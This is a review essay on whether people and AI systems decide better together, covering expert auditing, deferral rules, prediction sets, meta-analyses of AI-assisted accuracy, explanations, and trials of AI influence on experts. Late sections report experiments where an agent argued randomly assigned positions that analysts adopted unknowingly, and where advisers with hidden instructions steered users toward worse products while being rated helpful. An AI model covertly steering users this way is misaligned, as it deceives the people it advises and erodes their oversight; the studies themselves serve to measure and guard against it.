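An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still know something the formula leaves out. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this and applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The usual risk score adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

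The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts behind the score. For each pair, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions. They then recount the errors, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times. If the doctors had used only the nine facts, their real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones.

The doctors did much better than chance at choosing between patients whom a formula using only those nine facts could not tell apart. Among 1,000 such pairs, there were 44 in which doctors had admitted just one patient and just one turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right one in 42 of those 44.

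Yet the doctors were right about only 55% of all patients, while a rule of admitting those who scored above 7 was right about 79%. This comparison treats all errors as equal, but the doctors plainly put more weight on not missing patients who needed admission. They admitted 86% of patients and missed about 1% of those who needed it, whereas the rule missed 27%. There is also some doubt about the 42 pairs, because patients counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure in hospital, which a patient sent home could not have. Alur and colleagues think the problem is small, because a different specialist decided on procedures and they also counted patients who came back within 30 days.

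Passing the test is necessary for complementarity but doesn't guarantee it. In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use human judgment only to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm, and prove that this improves the algorithm's predictions.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) reply in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that better predictions may leave every decision unchanged. Suppose a program puts a patient's risk of readmission at 40%, and a nurse's opinion would move it to either 20% or 60%. If the hospital visits everyone above 10%, it will visit this patient whatever the nurse thinks, but if the threshold is 50%, her opinion could change the decision. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting someone equals the average loss from sticking with the machine's choice after hearing what that person knows.

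A test of the idea used 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, which makes 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, in all 25 combinations the X-rays on which a radiologist's reading most improved the prediction also tended to be those on which it was most valuable for the decision. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed condition, the probability needed to call a condition present rose to 83%. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's reading was then estimated to add nothing to the decision, although the readings themselves had not changed.

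### When nobody knows how good the machine is

All of this assumes that someone has measured the machine's accuracy. Often nobody has, because the program or the task is new, as when a scientist asks a language model to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a forecaster who knows her own record and can compare her forecasts with the machine's, but does not know how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. They look for a way of using the machine that is guaranteed not to raise her average error, as long as the machine's quality is within the range she thinks possible, and that lowers her error in at least some cases.

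Such a rule exists if the machine's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She takes the part of the machine's forecast that she could not have predicted from her own and adds a small fraction of it to her estimate. If the errors may be positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only when

γ < δ × V

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the machine's forecasts and the truth, and V is the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is error. If V is one fifth, δ has to be more than five times γ. A better forecaster has a smaller V, so she needs more assurance about the machine before she can safely use it. If she knew the machine's quality exactly, any information it added to her own would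 help.

Byun and Wilder then found that the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5 models (2025) was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 for the results of 43 survey experiments. Part of the 0.96 may come from luck, since two people who both give a toss-up 50% make identical errors. Changing the instructions lowered the correlation in several cases but made it negative only once, when the researchers asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments.

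### Sending each case to the person or the machine

If people weigh advice badly, a designer can instead use a rule that assigns each case to either the machine or a person to decide alone. This approach is called learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with presenting it as a way to improve joint accuracy and fairness, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a method for training the predictor and the rule together.

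Suppose a program reads 48 of 50 routine X-rays correctly and a radiologist reads 40 correctly. Of 50 unusual X-rays, the program reads 30 correctly and the radiologist 43. Alone, the program would be right in 78 of the 100 cases and the radiologist in 83. A rule that assigns the routine cases to the program and the unusual ones to the radiologist would get 91 right. This is complementarity without combining two opinions on any case, but the rule has to recognise the unusual cases in advance, and designers need records of how experts decide.

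Whether to send a case to an expert can also depend on how busy the experts are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system in which the cost of sending another case to an expert depends on how many are already waiting. Shah and colleagues' result suggests sending the cases in which an expert's view is most likely to change what happens, which may not be the cases she knows most about. A person and a machine can also divide a single task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes a system that assigns some patients to appointment slots and leaves the rest to a person.

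The radiologist has final authority over only the 50 cases she receives. The program decides the rest instead of advising her, and whoever wrote the sorting rule determined who decides each case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks of such systems. A hospital could let her reopen any case, but then she would again have to judge when to trust the program.

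### Narrowing the options

With prediction sets, a person still makes the choice in every case, but from a shorter list of options. A program scores every possible answer and removes those that score below a cut-off. The designers set the cut-off using cases with known answers, so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. A stricter cut-off makes the choice easier but removes the right answer more often.

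If 95% of the lists contain the right answer, a person who must choose from them can be right at most 95% of the time. If she picks correctly from 90% of the lists that contain it, she is right 85.5% of the time. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such lists on distorted photographs like those in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The program alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%.

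The 2,751 participants used one of two versions. In the strict version they had to choose from the list, and in the lenient version they could override the list by picking "Other" and giving a different answer. Participants answered more accurately with the strict version at every competitive cut-off.

This counts against the argument that people should have final authority because it improves accuracy, but the task favoured the strict version because participants saw the same picture as the program and had no outside facts with which to correct it. A doctor whose list left out malaria would have reason to add it if she knew that the patient had just returned from a malaria region.

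Under the strict version, she has no final authority when the list omits the right answer, and only partial authority otherwise. With just two options, such as jail and release, the design becomes a form of learning to defer, because the machine either makes the decision by listing one option or gives the judge no help by listing both. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the method to a series of choices in a wildfire game with 1,600 players, and includes a setting that controls how much freedom the player keeps.

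### Counterfactual harm

An aid can raise overall accuracy and still make some decisions worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case that a person would have got right without the aid but gets wrong with it. Nobody can observe both decisions under identical conditions, but researchers can use records of people working alone to bound how often such harm occurs.

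Suppose a doctor working alone gets 76 of 100 diagnoses right. A strict list would leave out the true diagnosis in 5 cases, including 2 that she got right.

- *At least 2 cases of harm:* she was right in those two, and the list would have made the right answer impossible.
- *At most 23:* in the other 95 cases she was wrong 21 times on her own. If shorter lists that contain the answer never make people less accurate on average, she would be wrong in no more than 21 of these with the list. Even if all 21 were cases she had previously got right, the total would be 21 + 2.

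An experiment can check the assumption about averages, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that it held except on very easy pictures. But it leaves a wide range of possible values. A stronger assumption is that anyone who would find the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter one, with everything else the same. This narrows the range to a single value, 2. No experiment can verify the stronger assumption, and Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on it when the stakes are high.

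Under the stronger assumption, designers can also cap the expected harm before anyone uses the aid. They take n past cases that people decided alone. For each possible cut-off, they count the number of cases, k, in which the person was right but the list would have left out the correct answer. They then choose a cut-off for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the cap. With 199 past cases and a cap of 2%, k can be at most 3. The guarantee covers the average over all cases, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group of patients.

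In the photograph data, every list that removed any options caused some harm, and capping harm at 1% ruled out the most accurate settings. How many spoiled decisions to accept in exchange for a larger number of corrected ones is a value judgment, like choosing a risk threshold. The doctor has particular reason to object to the spoiled ones, since she may have to sign a diagnosis she would not have made.

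Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that this way of defining harm can rank three treatments in a circle. Suppose the treatments rank C-B-A, from best to worst, for a third of patients, B-A-C for another third, and A-C-B for the rest. Then two thirds of patients do better on B than on A, two thirds on C than on B, and two thirds on A than on C. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected outcomes, which cannot produce a circle. The objection is weaker against a cap on an aid's harm, because the comparison is always with the same unaided person.

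Designers can also restrict the machine without restricting the person. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a system in which a person and a program exchange lists of possible answers over several rounds. One rule limits how often the program may leave out a right answer that was on the person's list, and another limits how often it may fail to add one that was missing. The person can still reject everything the program suggests, so she has the final say and may use the advice badly.

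## Laboratory experiments on accuracy

In theory, a person and a machine can be more accurate together than either is alone, but only if the person gives the machine's advice roughly the right weight. Laboratory experiments test whether people do this. Participants judge cases with known answers, such as photographs to label or hotel reviews that may be fake, with or without a program's advice. Researchers compare the scores of participants who had advice, participants who didn't, and the program alone.

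### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments, which gave them 370 results. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so they converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, and s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the fact that small experiments tend to exaggerate differences. It is about 0.96 with 20 participants in total and 0.99 with 100. Suppose people working alone get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If g is 0.64, people with the program's advice average about 76.4%.

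| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

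On average, the experiments found augmentation but not complementarity. If both overall averages held in the example and the program were more accurate than the unaided people, it would score about 78.7% alone, and the people it advised would score 2.3 points lower.

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

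Whether the person or the program was better alone mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that covered different tasks with the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate programs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the program. The figures fit that explanation. If human and machine errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Participants came close to that maximum with birds but fell far short of it with reviews, where their own judgment was little better than chance.

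People may also give their own judgment too much weight, which does little harm when they are more accurate than the program but a lot when they are less accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people underestimate accurate programs even after seeing their record. It also suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and feel that merely approving the machine's answer is wrong.

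The averages are a poor guide to any particular decision aid. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation among results in the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone. The 0.64 may also be too high, because they found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the −0.23.

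### Newer systems

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all tested systems older than today's language models. The loss may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the figures. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments narrowed the second gap to −0.20.

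Agents can misread papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation but not complementarity. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

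Some recent experiments differ from the average result. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved more problems than GPT-4o did alone. GPT-4o raised people's scores by an average of 24 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, raised them by 16. The gap between the two models was much smaller when people worked with them than when the models worked alone.

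In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the argument for dividing work between them, but the experiments in which they divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### A chance to learn

Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right.

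They went back through all 370 results and found 98 in which participants were given the right answers as they went along. They then estimated how this feedback and explanations were each related to g, measured against the better of person and machine. g was 0.34 higher with feedback, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69, so the true difference could be close to zero.

The pattern was clearer in experiments where the AI also explained its advice. In those experiments, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, a difference of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One possible reason is that people can check an explanation, and can learn from feedback which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

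The evidence for this is thin. The 0.30 estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback, so the effect may instead arise because the studies that gave feedback used more suitable tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They also examined three studies with published case-by-case data. In these, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if the cases contained some clue to when the AI was right.

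Many professionals could not get such feedback anyway. Judges get none on the defendants they jail, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment was needed.

### Explanations in general

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will spot bad advice. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) to test whether this works. People given both advice and an explanation did much better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but most of that gain came from the advice. They did only slightly better than people given the advice alone (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16), a difference of less than one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

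Even this may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that AI helped people more in experiments with explanations, but Haag's evidence is stronger because it compares people who received explanations with people in the same study who did not.

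The gain may be small partly because explanations make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation that only persuades people to accept advice will reduce under-reliance but not over-reliance.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 74.6% of correct advice when it came with written explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations that persuade people to follow advice more often still raise accuracy if the AI is usually right, but they don't make people better at catching its mistakes.

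Other experiments found that explanations did not improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral explanations from a language model made people follow its predictions more often but left their accuracy unchanged. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Seeing the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

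### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation might seem more useful, because it names facts that, if different, would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and would have granted it had she earned £45,000. She learns what counted against her, and perhaps how to contest the refusal or succeed next time, without having to understand the model.

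To find the explanation, a computer looks for an altered case, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case, and y′ is the score needed for a different decision. The first term penalizes missing that score, and d penalizes moving away from the real case. The computer repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which give the first term more weight, until the altered case's score is close enough to y′.

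To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and add up the results. Half of all applicants are within this deviation of the median, so it is larger for features that vary more. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that differs widely between applicants.

Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income and three for every £1,000 of savings, and the bank lends to anyone with 60 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000 has 45. The median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for savings.

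| Change that would bring her to 60 points | Distance |
|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| £5,000 more savings | 5/2.5 = 2 |
| £7,500 more income and £2,500 more savings | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 |

The change in income is the smallest, so the bank would tell her that she needed £45,000. With income measured in thousands of pounds and λ at 0.01, the search would stop at £40,000, because going further would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty for missing the target. With λ at 1, it would reach £44,950. The mixed change is never the smallest here, and Wachter and colleagues chose this measure partly because it favours explanations that alter few features.

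The explanation depends on the measure of distance as well as the model. If the median absolute deviation of savings were £5,000, the change in savings would have a distance of only 1, and the bank would tell the same applicant that she had saved too little. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several explanations.

Their method also treats the features as independent and uses no causal model. If the applicant changed jobs to earn £45,000, her short time in the new job might count against her in a more complicated model. She might also assume that any income above £45,000 would be enough. That is true of the simple model here, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such natural readings can be wrong for complex models.

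Counterfactual explanations can nevertheless expose a bad reason for a prediction. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race. They then asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. For both of the black students, the changes included being white. An official who saw that would have good grounds for rejecting the prediction. The same model's explanations for the white students did not include race, so an explanation without race does not prove that race had no influence.

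### Counterfactual explanations in use

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing these methods include any evaluation with users. In Haag's pooled results, counterfactual explanations had almost no effect beyond that of the advice alone (g = −0.02), but the interval, from −0.26 to 0.21, is consistent with a modest benefit or harm.

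Röber and colleagues asked 236 people online to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw no explanation. Some saw ordinary counterfactual explanations, which name a single value for a feature, such as a floor area of 120 square metres. Others saw counterfactual explanations that give a range of values, such as 120 to 140. People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people who saw no explanation. People who saw single values also did slightly better than those who saw no explanation, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of explanation.

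Participants later chose, house by house, whether to submit their own estimate or the AI's. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often. This was generally wise, since the AI's estimates tended to be closer, but it doesn't show that participants could tell its good estimates from its bad ones. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house, the explanations no longer significantly affected that choice.

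Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*. They showed 179 people four loan applications with an AI's prediction for each, two of them right and two wrong. Participants decided once before seeing an explanation and again afterwards. Those who saw counterfactual explanations got 0.31 more decisions right on average the second time. The gain was 0.45 among people told that the AI was 63% accurate. Among those told that it was 96% accurate, the gain was 0.15, which could be due to chance.

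Some of this gain may have come from taking a second look, because no group decided twice without an explanation. The published averages are also inconsistent. In the group that improved most, participants agreed with the AI in an average of 3.48 of the four cases after the explanation. Since two of the AI's predictions were wrong, their average number of correct answers could have been at most 2.52, but the paper reports 2.84. Chae and colleagues themselves conclude that participants lost accuracy by relying too much on the AI.

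*Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides better evidence of reduced over-reliance, but it tested counter-explanations, which argue for an answer other than the AI's instead of describing a change to the case. Showing them only when a participant's trust was high cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. The approach is similar to cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice.

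### Differences from real decisions

Many participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, though some were doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate how much an aid helps professionals. Professionals' judgment may also be good enough to improve on the machine's, as participants' judgment was in the experiment with birds.

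The stakes were low. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 results in the 2024 analysis came from artificial laboratory or online settings, and that only 141 definitely came from studies that paid participants for good performance. A participant who misjudges a loan application loses a small bonus at most, but a judge may face public blame if a released defendant commits a crime. That risk could make the judge study the advice more carefully or just jail more people.

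Experimenters also need cases with a known right answer so they can score participants. This excludes disagreements about how high a risk justifies detention. Counting correct answers treats every error as equally bad, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person could be worthwhile despite lowering average accuracy if that person prevents rare but very serious mistakes.

Finally, participants usually had only the information the program had, and sometimes less. In real work, people may have information the program lacks, as the emergency doctors did when they knew which patients took blood thinners. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and others that many experiments on AI advice do not give participants enough information for even an ideal decision-maker to identify the right answer. Participants in such experiments have no sound basis for overriding the advice.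 An experiment could supply one by giving each participant a relevant fact that the program lacks, such as that a defendant was in hospital on the day he missed court.

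## Laboratory experiments on who settles the decision

Researchers can find out who made a decision by varying the advice at random and checking whether the decision varies with it. This method is useful when more than one answer is defensible, so counting correct answers cannot show who decided. If a judge would release a defendant when the program recommended release, and jail the same defendant when it recommended jail, then the recommendation determines the decision even though the judge signs the order.

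### An agent with a randomly assigned opinion

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that when experts work with AI agents, the agent does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action would do. Each analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs.

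The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. The cooperative's board required a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out four decisions that each analyst faced before making a recommendation, on which competent people could differ.

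| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms that joined |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

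For each decision by each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, but to abandon it if the data clearly counted against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of this agreement was chance, because they would have matched the agent about half the time if they had ignored it. Suppose the agent settled a share *d* of the decisions and the analysts made the rest independently. They would match the agent in all of the first group and half of the second, so *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, which gives *d* = 0.72. This equals the trial's main estimate, that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

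Many of the analysts probably had no view of their own before the agent gave its preference. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor low trust in AI reliably protected them.

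Afterwards, most analysts could accurately recall what they had decided, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may not have been hiding anything, since someone who finds an argument convincing can honestly give it as her reason without saying where she heard it. But a manager who read the justification would take it for an independent judgment.

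### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending the service or closing it, and the agent's direct influence was much weaker here. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but that could easily be chance too (p = 0.110). With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a real effect of either size.

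The agent could also influence the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. For example, the choice of measure can decide the policy, even if nobody discusses the policy itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that farms with an adviser grow 6% more per hectare and spend 4% more per hectare. The service passes the board's threshold if the measure is yield per hectare, but fails if it is yield per unit of cost, because that gain is only about 2% (1.06/1.04).

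Herdagdelen and colleagues found some evidence that this happened. The agent's randomly assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with 50 people the figure may be partly due to chance.

### How much the trial proves

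KIberblick points out that the researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Late registration can let researchers choose the analysis that makes their results look best, which is a reason for more caution about the borderline results. But no plausible choice of analysis would turn a negligible effect into one of 72 points.

A bigger limitation is that the agent had instructions to take sides, so an ordinary agent might push its default choices less. Even without any instructions, though, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts followed such defaults as often as they followed the assigned ones (86% of the time), and made each decision independently, about 55% of them would make the same four analytical choices (0.86⁴). If they chose by coin flip, 6% would. Readers who saw the resulting studies agree might mistake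 one model's defaults for a consensus of experts.

The trial also used a single task with artificial data. The analysts were trained in the method but new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less. No group worked with a human colleague who argued for one option, so a persuasive person might have had just as much influence.

Deferring to the agent may have been sensible. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or coding in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But only the agent's opinions were assigned at random. People who worked without an agent may have differed in skill or effort, so we can't tell from these figures how many errors the agent prevented.

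*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) suggests the opposite. Twenty professionals with varying skill in data science used the same agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less. These participants also chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them may explain the results. Such checking can catch faulty code, but it is much less likely to reveal that an agent has chosen between two sound methods, because neither is a mistake.

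Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers, unlike the honest agent in the Anthropic trial, had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, such as a product that tied the buyer to a subscription. The 233 participants rated their options before and after getting advice. In financial choices, the hidden instructions raised preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87% of participants called one version of the steering adviser helpful and 79% called the other helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

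### Doctors and a failing machine

When a question has one right answer, a person who lets the machine decide will be wrong whenever the machine is. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each.

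The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that they got steadily worse. The AI was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

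Participants' final answers were 81.5% correct for the first ten sounds, below the AI's 90%. For the sounds in between, participants did better than the AI but worse than they did without it. For the last ten, their final answers were 58.3% correct. People who judged the sounds before seeing any advice were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the sounds had not become harder. Because there were only two possible answers, participants must have accepted wrong advice about 42% of the time in the last block.

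Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own first judgments fell sooner than their trust did, although those judgments were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors who disagreed with the AI to doubt themselves. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians have trouble learning from evidence against an AI's suggestions.

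Experience did not affect the heart-sound results, but it helped in a study by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
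|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Physicians trained to evaluate an AI's answers can still be misled by its errors. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. Half then had access to AI advice with errors in three of six cases. They averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. Because every physician took the course, the trial cannot show how much the course helped.

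A real hospital AI would rarely drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower or patchier decline would probably be harder to notice, and doctors on a ward are also short of time. But they can examine the patient and look at other tests, which participants in the heart-sound study could not do.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. The software might delay its recommendation, show it only on request, or require the user to enter an answer first. Answering first gives users a judgment of their own to compare with the recommendation, when they might otherwise start from the recommendation and look for reasons to agree.

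*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing people the advice and an explanation, but participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it.

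Schlicker and colleagues expected the same. They had half of their participants classify each sound before seeing the recommendation, and then let them revise their answers. This did not improve overall accuracy. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, 52.1% of final answers were correct among those who judged first, compared with 64.6% among those who saw the advice first. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that this gap, taken alone, could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that judging first is a reliable safeguard, though it provides little evidence that doing so is harmful.

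Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice helps only if people keep to it when the AI disagrees. Participants who had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and whose confidence was falling, had a reason to defer to it. The analysts who switched sides 60% of the time had also formed a view before the agent contradicted it. KIberblick reports that the researchers in that trial suggest having agents ask for the user's view first, or present the best argument for each option. The second idea looks more promising because it gives the user a counterargument to the agent's case.

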